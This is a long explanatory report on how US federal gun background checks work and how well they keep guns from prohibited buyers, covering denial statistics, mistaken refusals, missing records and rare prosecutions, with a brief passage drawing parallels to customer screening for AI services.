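# Did Background Checks Keep Guns from Prohibited Buyers, and Would Screening Customers of AI Services Reduce Misuse?

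## How the Brady background check works

The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act of 1993 is a United States federal law that requires licensed gun dealers to have customers checked against official records before handing over a gun. It amended the Gun Control Act of 1968, which prohibited certain people from having guns but gave dealers no practical way to identify them. The Act is named after James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, who survived being shot in the head during the March 1981 attempt on Reagan's life and later championed the law. Its supporters reasoned that if dealers turned prohibited people away, fewer of those people would have guns and use them against others.

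### Who may not have a gun

Congress passed the 1968 Act after the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King. It requires anyone in the business of selling guns to hold a federal licence, and it bars certain groups from having guns at all. A member of one of these groups is a "prohibited person". ATF's *Identify Prohibited Persons*, a page from the federal bureau that licenses dealers and enforces the gun laws, lists nine groups who may neither receive nor possess a gun:

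1. people convicted of a crime punishable by more than one year in prison, which in practice mostly means felons;
2. fugitives from justice;
3. unlawful users of a controlled substance, and people addicted to one;
4. people whom a court or similar authority has "adjudicated as a mental defective" (the statute's phrase) or committed to a mental institution;
5. people in the country illegally, along with most holders of temporary visas;
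6. people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
7. people who have renounced US citizenship;
8. people under a court order not to harass, stalk or threaten an intimate partner or that partner's child;
9. people convicted of a misdemeanour crime of domestic violence.

A tenth group, people under indictment for a crime in the first category, may not receive a gun but may keep any they already have until a conviction becomes final. Congress added the two domestic-violence categories in 1994 and 1996, so the list was shorter at the start of the Brady period than it is today. Separately, a dealer may not sell a handgun to anyone under 21, or a rifle or shotgun to anyone under 18.

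The first category depends on the maximum sentence the law allowed, regardless of what the judge imposed. It excludes offences that a state classes as misdemeanours if the maximum is two years or less. According to guidance from the Washington State Patrol (2023), a conviction also generally stops counting once a state has expunged it, pardoned the offender or restored the offender's civil rights. Two people with the same criminal past can therefore differ in status because they were convicted in different states, and whoever runs a check has to know the later history of a case as well as the verdict.

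### From a signature to a search

Between 1968 and 1994, the federal system relied on gun buyers to tell the truth. The buyer signed a form declaring that he was not a prohibited person, the dealer filed it, and nobody checked the declaration against any record unless state law required it. Lying on the form was a crime, but in most states a felon who lied could still buy a gun.

The Brady Act changed this in two stages, and much of the research makes sense only if readers distinguish between them. The Act's sponsors first wanted a seven-day wait for handguns. After six years of debate, Congress settled on an interim scheme and a permanent one. *Gun Control* (Krouse 2019), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, gives the dates and mechanics of both.

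The interim scheme ran from 28 February 1994 to 29 November 1998 and covered only handguns sold by dealers. The dealer sent the buyer's details to the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lived, usually a sheriff or police chief, who had up to five business days to look for a disqualifying record. The dealer had to hold the gun until the time ran out or the officer cleared the buyer. Eighteen states already had equivalent laws, so the new requirements changed practice only in the other 32. Researchers later used this division as a natural experiment.

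Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, challenged the interim scheme's requirement that local officers check buyers as unconstitutional. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress may not compel state and local officers to carry out a federal programme. The decision ended the officers' duty to check but left the dealers' waiting period in force. Most police departments went on checking voluntarily for the remaining seventeen months of the interim scheme.

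On 30 November 1998, the permanent scheme replaced checks by local police with a computer search, the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs. It applies in every state and covers rifles and shotguns as well as handguns. The federal waiting period ended on the same date, as Congress had planned. Because the change both widened the check and removed the wait, findings from before the change may not hold after it. If some of the early benefit came from making people wait, an instant check would not provide it.

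### One purchase, step by step

Someone buying a pistol from a shop fills in ATF Form 4473, attesting that they are not a prohibited person, that they are who they say they are, and that they are the actual buyer. The last statement is meant to catch straw purchases, in which someone who can pass the check buys a gun for someone else. A false answer is a federal crime. The dealer examines a government-issued identity document, usually a driving licence, and then submits the buyer's name, sex, race, date of birth and state of residence. The buyer does not give fingerprints, and a social security number is optional but reduces the risk of a mix-up.

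Where the request goes depends on the state. When Krouse wrote, dealers in 30 states sent every request to the FBI, 13 states ran all their own checks through NICS, and seven split the checks with the FBI, typically running those for handguns themselves. In half the states, a buyer could show the dealer a qualifying gun permit instead of undergoing a check at the counter.

The search compares the buyer's details with four sets of records:

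- the Interstate Identification Index, which holds criminal histories;
- the National Crime Information Center, which holds warrants, protection orders and similar files;
- the NICS Indices, which hold records of prohibited people that the other two would miss, such as those with a disqualifying mental health history;
- immigration databases, if the buyer is not a US citizen.

NICS checks only indirectly whether a buyer is a felon or a fugitive. It searches for a record of that status, filed by some agency under a name and birth date close enough to his.

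The check returns one of four answers. "Proceed" means the search found nothing disqualifying, and the dealer may complete the sale. "Denied" means it found a prohibiting record, and the dealer must refuse the sale. "Canceled" means the dealer supplied too little information. "Delayed" means the records suggest the buyer might be prohibited but are inconclusive. A typical cause is an arrest with no recorded outcome, in which case an FBI examiner has to contact a court or police department to learn how the case ended.

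Most buyers never face this last problem, though sources differ on how quickly checks are completed. Krouse says that about two-thirds of FBI checks finish within hours or minutes, and nearly another fifth are delayed but resolved within the legal time limit. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, says in *Background Check Procedures* that more than 90 per cent produce an answer within minutes.

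If the FBI has not answered within three business days, federal law allows but does not require the dealer to go ahead with the sale, known as a delayed sale. Some retailers prefer to wait. The count leaves out the day of the request, weekends and state holidays, according to *Fast Facts* (2021) from NSSF, the gun industry's trade association. For a check begun on a Friday, the three days are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the buyer can collect the gun on Thursday. This rule means that a prohibited buyer may get a gun because a record is incomplete, whereas requiring an answer before every sale could hold up eligible buyers. In 2022 Congress required the FBI to also ask state and local agencies about juvenile and mental health records when the buyer is under 21, and extended the limit to ten business days if there is a possible disqualification.

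Examiners keep working on an open case for up to 30 days, and NICS deletes it after 88 days whether or not they have resolved it. If they learn in that time that the buyer was prohibited and the dealer has already sold the gun, the FBI passes the case to ATF, whose agents have to recover it.

A buyer who is denied can appeal. The dealer is never told the reason for a denial, but the buyer can demand it from the agency that ran the check, which must reply within five business days. If the record is wrong or belongs to someone else, the agency has to correct it. Most denials overturned on appeal are cases of mistaken identity, as one would expect from a search by name.

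After a check, the FBI keeps records of denials indefinitely but must destroy records identifying approved buyers within 24 hours, because Congress has forbidden a national register of guns or owners. The dealer keeps the paper form. When police recover a gun at a crime scene, ATF can trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer and then to the first retail buyer, but federal records usually end there.

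### What the Supreme Court has done to the list

The categories of people barred from having guns looked settled for decades until 2022, when the Supreme Court held in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that a modern gun law must be consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. People charged with illegal possession then began to argue that no such tradition supported disarming them.

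The Supreme Court upheld the gun ban for people under domestic-violence restraining orders in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), finding enough historical support for temporarily disarming someone who poses a clear threat of physical violence to another. In *United States v. Hemani*, decided on 18 June 2026, all nine justices agreed that prosecuting a man under the ban for drug users violated the Second Amendment, with seven of them joining Justice Gorsuch's opinion in full, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) recounts. The man kept a gun at home and told police that he used marijuana about every other day, but prosecutors offered no proof that his drug use had made him dangerous. The government compared the ban with old laws against "habitual drunkards", but the Court answered that those laws concerned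 people incapable of running their own lives, served other purposes, and generally gave the person a hearing first.

Gorsuch called the ruling narrow. The category remains in the statute, and the Court left room to prosecute addicts, people intoxicated at the time, and users whom the government can show to be dangerous. ATF had already tightened its definition in January. According to *Revising Definition of “Unlawful User of or Addicted to Controlled Substance”* (2026), the old wording dated from 1996 and was meant to help NICS operate. It let examiners infer current drug use from evidence such as a recent conviction or a failed test. The new rule drops those inferences and requires regular use, and a database is much less likely to contain evidence of that.

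Whether the gun ban can be enforced against felons, by far the most important group in practice, now depends on where they live. Most federal appeals courts uphold the ban for everyone with a felony conviction. A minority, including the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decide case by case and have exempted some people whose crimes were not violent (Congressional Research Service, *The Second Amendment at the Supreme Court*, 2026). One was Charles Hembree, whose only relevant conviction was for possessing methamphetamine. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling in his favor, but in October 2026 the Court declined to hear the case (Charles, *Feds Tried to Disarm Him, but SCOTUS Just Said No*, 2026). The Court has also turned away felons who lost in the lower courts. On 16 November it declined to hear twelve more challenges to the federal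 felon ban or its state equivalents, and ten others were listed for discussion on 4 December (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/16/2026*, 2026). Declining to hear a case does not decide the legal question, so the appeals courts remain divided.

The nine categories therefore remain in the statute, with narrow exceptions to two of them. An instant check is poorly suited to applying those exceptions. A clerk or a computer can find a felony conviction in seconds, but can't determine whether a judge would consider that felon dangerous enough to disarm.

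### Sales that nobody has to check

The checks described so far apply to the primary market, meaning sales by licensed dealers. The secondary market consists of all other transfers, from gifts between brothers to sales of stolen pistols. Federal law requires no check in the secondary market, so two residents of the same state who are not in the gun business can trade a gun without filling out a form, whether at a gun show, through an online advertisement or at home. The seller commits a crime if he has reasonable cause to believe that the buyer is prohibited, but he has no duty to find out. Some states require checks on private sales, or a permit before any purchase.

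A private seller cannot legally transfer a gun directly to a private buyer in another state. The gun has to go through a dealer, who treats it as his own stock and runs the background check.

Whether someone who sells guns is a private seller or a dealer depends on the legal definition. From 1986, people needed a licence if they repeatedly bought and resold guns with "the principal objective of livelihood and profit". In 2022 Congress broadened the requirement to cover people who do so "to predominantly earn a profit", which includes some who sell guns as a sideline. Occasional sales from a personal collection remain exempt.

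In a 2015 national survey of gun owners, 22 per cent of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a background check. *Can universal background checks curb gun violence?* (The Journalist's Resource, 2019) describes this as the estimate that researchers and reporters usually cite. The respondents were adults willing to answer questions about their guns, so the figure is weak evidence of how criminals get theirs.

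### Four things a check might achieve

Because the secondary market exists, the claim that background checks "stopped" some number of criminals can mean at least four things:

1. attempts refused: how many times a check ended in a denial;
2. guns not acquired from dealers: how many prohibited people failed to buy from a shop, or never tried because they expected to fail;
3. guns not acquired at all: how many of those people also failed to get a gun anywhere else;
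4. harm prevented: how many shootings, robberies or suicides did not happen as a result.

Let *R* be the number of people refused, *p* the share of them who were in fact prohibited, and *d* the number of prohibited people whom the check deterred from trying to buy. Only *R* comes directly from official records. The check keeps *pR* + *d* prohibited people from buying at a dealer. If a share *s* of them get a gun another way, including through a straw buyer, (*pR* + *d*)(1 − *s*) are left without one. This shift to other sources is called displacement.

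The effect of background checks depends on how many of the prohibited people they stop find a gun elsewhere, as some invented figures show. If checks refuse 1,000 people, 950 of them correctly, and deter another 250 prohibited people from trying, then 1,200 prohibited people did not buy from a dealer. If three-quarters of them find another source, 300 go without a gun. If only a quarter do, 900 go without. There are 1,000 refusals in both cases, so checks that produce many refusals can have a large effect, a small one or, if everybody finds another seller, none.

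The last step, from guns to harm, needs its own evidence, because some people who are kept from getting a gun would never have fired it, and others will use a knife instead. A waiting period may also reduce harm without keeping guns from prohibited buyers, by giving an eligible buyer who meant to shoot himself time to change his mind. Studies that follow refused buyers and studies that compare death rates between states measure different points in this chain, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

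Companies that sell access to AI models face the same chain. Most people use these models through an AI account, a registered login with the company that runs the model. Software developers use a programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model and is normally tied to an account too. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without an account. Customer screening, or "know-your-customer", means checking who a customer is, and whether they meet set criteria, before or during access. A company that screens can count the people it turns away. It is harder to find out how many of them give up, how many come back under another name or switch to a model with no screening, and how much misuse the refusals prevent. Thirty years of gun checks may offer some guidance on these questions.

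## What the counts of refused sales show

The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics counts refusals by adding the FBI's figures to those of the state and local agencies that run their own checks. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) reports about 22.4 million applications for guns or gun permits in 2021, of which the agencies denied about 371,000, or 1.7 per cent. From February 1994 to the end of 2021, there were 314.1 million applications and 4.8 million denials.

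The newer denial figures cover only the FBI's share of the checks. The FBI refused 116,587 transactions in 2023, according to its *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), and more than 110,000 in 2024, according to Giffords' *NICS Reporting Procedures*. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026) reports that checks of all kinds fell from a record 39.3 million in 2020 to 25.05 million in 2025. Many of these checks are unrelated to a sale. The gun industry's adjusted count for 2025 is 14.6 million, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for December, Q4 and Annual 2025* (2026). That count leaves out purchases made with a qualifying permit, which 28 states now offer.

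In 2021 the FBI refused 1.4 per cent of the applications it handled, state agencies 1.8 per cent and local agencies 2.5 per cent. The difference comes almost entirely from permits to purchase, which state and local agencies issue and the FBI does not. Without those permits, all three rates are between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. Illinois, which requires both a permit and a check at the shop, refused 9.2 per cent of permit applications but only 0.7 per cent of shop checks, presumably because it had already refused permits to most ineligible buyers. Other differences between states are harder to explain. Tennessee refused 5 per cent of instant checks and Florida 1.2 per cent, while Connecticut refused seven out of almost 170,000.

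### Grounds for refusal

Felony convictions are the most common reason for denials but account for only about a third of them. The table gives the 2021 percentages from Davis and colleagues for agencies that reported their reasons.

| Ground for denial | All agencies | FBI | State | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felony conviction | 35 | 49 | 24 | 17 |
| Under indictment or similar charge | 6 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
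| Felony arrest with no recorded outcome | 5 | – | 10 | 3 |
| Bar under state law | 19 | 8 | 28 | 24 |
| Drug use or addiction | 7 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Mental health commitment or ruling | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Domestic-violence misdemeanour | 6 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Fugitive or subject of a warrant | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Protection or restraining order | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unlawful presence in the US | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
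| Other, including local law | 6 | 0 | 9 | 22 |

These shares are approximate because the FBI records only the first reason for refusal it finds, while some other agencies record every reason or only the most serious one. The state-law row covers people whom federal law would allow to buy a gun, such as those with certain juvenile offences or with misdemeanours other than domestic violence. Some states also prohibit sales to people who have an arrest with no recorded outcome, though federal law does not.

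Felony grounds accounted for 73 per cent of denials in 1999 and 46 per cent in 2021. Because a larger share of denials in 2021 were for other reasons, equal numbers of denials in the two years would not represent equal amounts of risk.

### What a denial leaves out

A denial does not necessarily keep a gun from a dangerous person, although campaigners often treat it that way. Giffords credits the checks with stopping more than 5.1 million ineligible purchasers from getting a gun from a licensed dealer. The qualification about dealers is correct and important, but "purchasers" is too strong, because someone who tries three shops can produce three denials. Also, about a quarter of the 2021 denials were for permits rather than particular sales. About 35,000 of those were for permits to carry a gun, and some of the applicants may already have owned one.

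A buyer who is refused may still get a gun elsewhere. Amnesty International USA, which supports wider checks, lists buying from a private seller first among the ways around them. Some denials also come after the dealer has handed over the gun, as did 3,672 of the FBI denials that ATF sent to its field offices in 2021.

The count also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out prohibited people who never try to buy a gun, and there are probably many of them. *Who Are the Murderers (and Voluntary Manslaughterers)?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, puts the share of American adults with a felony conviction at about 7.5 per cent. If felons applied as often as everyone else and the checks caught them all, roughly that share of applications would be refused because of a felony. In 2021 the figure was 0.8 per cent. Some felons have had their rights restored, some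 don't want a gun, and some are missing from the records, but it's hard to believe that these explain the whole gap.

It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the checks. A felon who stays away because he expects to be refused has been deterred, while one who would have bought from a friend anyway has not, and neither appears in the records. For the same reason, a fall in the refusal rate is ambiguous, since a check that deterred every prohibited person would produce no correct denials. The rate for felony grounds was 1.7 per cent in 1999 and half that in 2021. Felons may have learned to avoid dealers, but applications also rose by 160 per cent over the period, and an increase in eligible buyers would lower the rate even if no felon changed his behaviour.

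### Whether most denials are mistakes

The economist John Lott (2018), writing in *The New York Times*, objected that a large share of the people refused were never prohibited. He blamed the search by name and cited Ronnie Coleman, a Virginia man refused in 2012 because a felon from his Texas home town had a similar name and birth date. Lott's main evidence was that the system issued 377,283 denials between 2006 and 2010, but federal prosecutors charged only 460 people. He inferred that the government dropped a high percentage of cases because it had refused the wrong person. A more recent GunsAmerica article, *Lott*, gives his estimate of mistaken denials as more than 99 per cent of the total.

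In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *NICS Data Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, called background-check denials "mostly false" because 100,000 of them in one year had produced 12 federal convictions. He also said he believed that Black buyers were three times as likely as white buyers to be falsely denied, and Hispanic buyers twice as likely, because names cluster within ethnic groups. Shared names could plausibly have this effect, but the government has not published the figures needed to test this. The House passed Massie's bill with Democratic support. It would require the government to publish those figures every year.

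Prosecutors leave most denials alone for reasons unrelated to the buyer's innocence, so the small number of prosecutions does not show that most denials were mistaken. ATF sends its field offices only the cases that meet its guidelines or those of the local US attorney, and in 2021 it did not refer 91 per cent of the FBI's denials. Lott has treated such cases as though ATF had cleared the buyer, according to *John Lott Continues To Spin Data To Dismiss Background Check System* by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. But the buyer is still refused the gun when ATF declines to investigate. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, checked the government report behind Lott's figures and found that wrongful denial was the recorded reason for not prosecuting in fewer than 0.1 per cent of denials.

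Appeals are better evidence. The figures below cover FBI denials. The 2014 and 2019 figures come from NRA-ILA (2016) and NRA-ILA (2020), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm. The 2024 appeal figures come from the House Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Due Process Protection Act of 2025* (2025).

| Year | Denials | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
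| 2014 | 90,895 | – | 4,411 | 4.9 |
| 2019 | 103,592 | 19,278 | about 5,200 | 5.0 |
| 2023 | 116,587 | 22,615 | 6,263 | 5.4 |
| 2024 | over 110,000 | 23,613 | 5,492 | about 5 |

More than one denial in twenty could be wrong, since four in five refused buyers never appeal. NRA-ILA argues that some wrongly refused people find the process intimidating. It can also be expensive. Lott describes a Florida man who spent $3,600 on legal fees to correct his record. In 2023 the FBI left 17 per cent of appeals unresolved.

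The true rate could also be lower, because a reversal does not always mean that the original decision was wrong. Mistaken identity was the largest category in 2023, but it accounted for only 1,981 of the 6,263 reversals. Another 1,202 involved a restoration of rights, an expungement or a pardon. Some of those people had cleared their records years earlier and the database did not yet show it, so their denials were errors. Others may have gone to court after the refusal and then appealed, so the denial was correct when it was made. An appeal can also succeed because a state's records are too incomplete to prove a prohibition that does exist. The reversals in a given year can also concern denials from the year before.

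Appeals therefore don't establish a maximum or minimum error rate. If everyone who did not appeal in 2023 was prohibited, and every reversal corrected a real mistake, the rate was about 5 per cent. If people who did not appeal were wrongly refused as often as those whose appeals the FBI decided, the rate was about a third. The second assumption seems much too pessimistic, since people who know they have no disqualifying record have the most reason to appeal.

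An estimate that 99 per cent of denials were mistakes is too high, though. The FBI upheld 12,406 denials on appeal in 2023, equal to more than a tenth of that year's total. Even if every other denial that year was a mistake, the error rate could not have exceeded 90 per cent unless the FBI was also wrong to reject thousands of those appeals.

An audit avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal. The Justice Department's Inspector General re-examined 447 denials for a 2016 report and found one mistake, as The Trace notes. A review of files should catch cases where an examiner misread a record, but it may miss cases where the record was wrong or belonged to someone else with a similar name. Together, the audit and the appeals suggest that most denials are correct, probably nine in ten or more. That still leaves thousands of eligible people wrongly refused each year.

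### How many killers were already barred

Even a background check that made no mistakes could stop only people on the list. In *Criminal Records of Homicide Offenders*, Cook, Ludwig and Braga (2005) traced the Illinois arrests and convictions from 1990 to 2000 of all 884 state residents aged 18 to 64 whom police arrested for murder or manslaughter in 2001, and compared them with the state's other 7.9 million residents of the same ages. Of those arrested, 42.6 per cent had a felony conviction from that period, against 3.9 per cent of everyone else.

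From these two shares they calculated the population-attributable risk, the proportion of homicides that would not happen if people with a record killed no more often than people without one. It equals (*c* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *c* is the share of killers with a record and *q* is the share of the population with one. Here it is (0.426 − 0.039)/(1 − 0.039), or about 40 per cent. For convictions from the last five years alone, it is 31 per cent.

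For a gun ban, 40 per cent is close to a best case because it assumes that the ban removes all of the extra danger felons pose, including killings with knives and fists. The other 57 per cent of those arrested had no felony conviction in the previous eleven years, and most of them could probably have passed a check. This is uncertain because the study did not look at other grounds for refusal, such as domestic-violence misdemeanours and restraining orders, and had no convictions from other states or from before 1990. These omissions make the list of prohibited buyers appear to cover fewer of those arrested than it did. On the other hand, Cook and colleagues counted a conviction wherever the court record was unclear. They also had to use arrest as a proxy for guilt, at a time when police in the Midwest made an arrest in only about 60 per cent of homicides.

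National figures from the same era are similar. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that 44 per cent of people charged with murder in large urban counties in 2004 had a prior felony conviction as an adult. Correctional News' *Study* (2006) reports a figure of 38 per cent for violent felons of all kinds in the 75 largest counties between 1990 and 2002. All of this evidence is more than twenty years old, and the list of prohibited people has changed since, but in all three results a felony check would have missed more than half of the offenders.

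Most people on the list do not kill anyone. The Illinois figures imply that roughly 307,000 adults had a recent felony conviction, and police arrested 377 of them, about one in 800, for homicide in 2001. Preventing one killing could therefore take a great many correct refusals, even if nobody who was refused found a gun elsewhere.

Those 377 people had convictions that should have kept them from buying a gun at a shop. The Illinois files do not show whether any of them had tried to, or where those who used a gun got it. National totals of denials cannot show this either.

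## Missing records, expired time limits and unprosecuted denials

A prohibited person can buy a gun from a dealer if nobody filed his record, if the FBI runs out of time to find it, or if he gives a false name. If the check does stop the sale, prosecutors almost never charge him. Mass shootings in 2007, 2015 and 2017 exposed the first two weaknesses, and auditors have since measured how common they are.

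### Missing records

On 16 April 2007, Seung-Hui Cho, a student at Virginia Tech, shot and killed 32 people with two pistols he had bought from licensed dealers after passing a background check for each. Sixteen months before the shooting, a Virginia judicial officer had found him a danger to himself because of mental illness and ordered him into outpatient treatment. That finding made him a prohibited person under federal law, but Virginia reported only people whom a court had ordered into hospital, so the checks missed it.

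No federal law required Virginia to report him. Most of the records that NICS searches come from the states, which share them voluntarily. After *Printz*, Congress was in a weak position to order state officials to do more, so it offered states money instead. Under the NICS Improvement Amendments Act of 2007, states that improved their reporting could receive grants, states that did not could lose some other federal funding, and federal agencies had to share their own records. To qualify for the grants, a state also had to give people barred on mental health grounds a way to regain their gun rights.

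The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that the number of mental health records states had made available rose from about 126,000 in October 2004 to 1.2 million in October 2011. Twelve states supplied most of the increase, while almost half of all states added fewer than 100 records each. The count starts three years before the Act, so the Act cannot have caused all of the growth.

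Another well-known gap was in the federal government's own records. On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley killed 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. An Air Force court martial had convicted him in 2012 of assaulting his wife and stepson. The public radio station HPPR lists several events in his past, any one of which should have kept him from getting the gun. But the Air Force never sent the FBI his fingerprints or the outcome of his case, and he passed the background checks. A federal judge later held the government 60 per cent responsible for the deaths and injuries.

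The armed forces failed to submit records in many cases besides Kelley's. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed 2,502 convictions of service members from 2015 and 2016, and found that the armed forces had not submitted fingerprints for 24 per cent of them and had not submitted the final outcome for 31 per cent.

Congress responded with the Fix NICS Act of 2018. Each federal agency must now certify twice a year whether it is sending its records and follow a plan with targets. Political appointees at an agency that falls short can lose their bonuses. States must draw up similar plans, and those that comply get preference for grants.

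GAO's 2020 report *Gun Control* shows that the number of records in the NICS Indices more than doubled between 2010 and 2019. But most of that decade came before the 2018 Act, and some agencies still failed to meet their obligations afterward. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes an audit that found the Department of Homeland Security did not consistently submit the required data between July 2019 and June 2021. Its agencies often failed to add the outcomes of criminal cases.

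The share of necessary records still missing is unknown, because nobody has a full list of the people who should be in the files. The records already there are also hard to count. In 2015 only 22 states took part in a voluntary scheme for marking which criminal histories bar a person from buying a gun, according to GAO's 2016 report *Gun Control*. If a state has not marked a record, an examiner may have to work out whether it bars the sale before the time limit for the check expires.

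### Sales after the time limit

On 17 June 2015, Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. He had first tried to buy the pistol he used on 11 April. The FBI's search found a recent drug arrest with no recorded outcome, so an examiner delayed the sale to look for the police report. Roof had admitted possessing the drug, and James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the report would have been enough to refuse him as an unlawful drug user. But the arrest record named the wrong police agency, and the examiner never reached the right one. After three business days, the dealer was legally allowed to complete the sale and did so.

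This case, which campaigners often cite, is a weaker argument for a longer time limit than it looks, because the FBI still did not have the report two months after Roof applied. The examiner needed an accurate record more than extra days. The legal ground for refusing him has also narrowed. Under the definition of an unlawful user that ATF adopted in January 2026, one admission of possession would probably not be enough by itself.

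The table shows how often checks exceed the time limit and how many of the resulting sales the FBI referred to ATF because the buyer turned out to be prohibited.

| Year | Checks unfinished at the time limit | Sales passed to ATF for recovery of the gun |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 84,520 | about 3,600 |
| 2015 | 271,359 | – |
| 2016 | 303,146 | 4,170 |
| 2021 | – | 3,672 |
| 2023 | – | 3,139 |

The figures for unfinished checks come from ThinkProgress, a former liberal news site, whose figures on domestic-violence cases also imply the 2003 sales total. The 2016 sales figure comes from the television station 6abc, the 2021 figure from Davis and colleagues, and the 2023 figure from the FBI. The FBI warns that some of its cases may not have involved a completed sale. The trend is uneven. The Journalist's Resource cites a Wall Street Journal analysis, from 2022 or earlier, that found these sales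 had doubled in recent years, but the 2021 and 2023 totals are below the 2016 total.

Domestic-violence convictions cause a disproportionate share of these sales. Between the fiscal years 2006 and 2015, GAO found, about 6,700 guns went to people whose domestic-violence records should have stopped them. Nearly all of those buyers had misdemeanour convictions and relatively few were under protection orders:

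| Fiscal years 2006–2015 | Denials | Denials after the time limit | Guns already handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-violence misdemeanour | 59,000 | 18,000 | 6,221 |
| Protection order | 30,000 | 2,000 | 559 |

About one in ten people refused because of a domestic-violence misdemeanour already had the gun when the refusal came, compared with about one in fifty of those refused because of a protection order. The rates differ because an assault conviction counts as a domestic-violence misdemeanour only if the offence involved force and the victim was a partner or close family member, and court records often omit these details. The examiner then has to ask the state for them. The table also shows that in roughly two-thirds of the late refusals for misdemeanours, the gun had not been sold, because the dealer chose to wait, state law required the dealer to wait, or the buyer had not come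 back.

A longer limit would help in these cases. In fiscal 2015 the FBI completed 90 per cent of its domestic-violence misdemeanour denials within seven business days. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2021 to extend the limit to at least ten days, which would have covered most of those denials, but the Senate never took it up. Most of the people waiting longer would be eligible buyers, since in 2016 about 70 checks ran past the limit for every sale that the FBI later referred to ATF.

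That ratio makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the FBI never finishes many of the late checks. NSSF's *Compliance Unveiled* (2026), a set of slides for gun dealers, gives the FBI's own breakdown for buyers over 21. Of every 100 checks, 71 produce an answer within seconds, 20 take an examiner up to half an hour, and nine need further research. About 95 end in approval, one ends in denial, and four never get an answer. If there are nearly four unresolved checks for each of the roughly 110,000 denials the FBI issues in a year, around 400,000 checks a year lapse without a decision. Some dealers will have refused to sell without an answer. Nobody knows how many of the buyers were prohibited, and nobody is likely to find out once NICS has deleted the files.

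When the FBI discovers a mistake in time, ATF appears to recover the gun in most cases. The Justice Department's inspector general found that ATF had recovered 93 per cent of a sample of 125 guns that needed recovering, 6abc reports. The sample is small, the review dates from 2016, and ATF told the station that its current success rate was not public. The buyer has also had the gun for days or weeks by the time ATF recovers it, and in a domestic violence case that may be the period that matters most.

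### False names

A search by name cannot find the record of someone who gives a false name. In 2001 GAO sent undercover investigators to licensed dealers in five states with counterfeit identity documents in fictitious names, and they bought guns in all five. The checks worked as designed but found no disqualifying records because the identities were invented.

The test showed that the method could work, but not how often prohibited people use it. The test was also small, and identity documents have since become harder to forge. The safeguard still depends on a shop assistant checking the card properly. ATF's *Fact Sheet* records that inspectors cited dealers 7,134 times in fiscal year 2025 for failing to verify or record the buyer's identity document. Many of those citations were probably for badly completed forms rather than for failing to identify the buyer.

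### Denials that nobody prosecutes

A prohibited person who signs Form 4473 and then fails the check has usually made a false statement on a federal form, and the government has his name and address. Almost nothing happens to him. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018) traced what became of the federal denials from fiscal 2017, and the FBI has published similar figures for 2023:

| | Fiscal 2017 | 2023 |
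|---|---|---|
| Federal denials | 112,090 | 116,587 |
| Cases sent to ATF field offices | 12,710 | 9,009 |
| Prosecuted (2017) or indicted (2023) | 12 | 14 |

By the end of 2023, the courts had convicted five of the 14 people indicted, three for lying to a dealer and two for having a gun while prohibited. The final totals will be higher, because these counts were taken early, in June 2018 and at the end of 2023, and the typical case that ATF recommends for prosecution stays open for about four years. But on the 2017 figures, a refused buyer's chance of prosecution was about one in 9,000, so prosecution would still be rare unless the totals were many times higher.

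The prosecution rate for denied buyers used to be higher, though it was never high. It was about one in 820 from 2006 to 2010, according to figures Lott cites. NRA-ILA complained in 2016 that the Obama administration was prosecuting fewer denied buyers while asking for new restrictions on everyone else.

Mistaken denials explain little of this, since ATF decided that only 231 of the people in the 9,009 cases from 2023 were not prohibited. Federal prosecutors told GAO that these cases can take a lot of work and may do less for public safety than other cases involving gun violence. They generally want an aggravating factor, such as a violent felony or several serious offences in a short time. Officials in ATF's field offices said that referrals, which had risen from about 5,200 in 2011 to 12,700 in 2017, were taking up limited staff time.

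Prosecutors also have to prove that the buyer knew his answer was false, which Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, told HPPR is "extremely difficult". The rules on which convictions count are complicated enough that someone who got probation fifteen years ago may honestly believe he isn't a felon. Goodwin said this excuse is weaker if the buyer has been refused repeatedly.

The experience of some states shows that more prosecution is possible. GAO interviewed officials from 13 states. Ten of these states did not investigate or prosecute refused buyers, but the other three investigated a high proportion of them. One of the three reported about 1,900 referrals for prosecution in 2017 and about 470 convictions. That is roughly forty times as many convictions as there were federal prosecutions arising from that year's denials in the rest of the country.

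The best argument for following that state's example is that a real risk of prosecution would deter some of the prohibited buyers whom the database misses. A prohibited person can get a gun from a dealer if nobody filed his conviction, and he loses only a little time if the check finds it. While the penalty for trying is close to zero, he has good reason to try, and to try again at another shop if the first check was merely slow.

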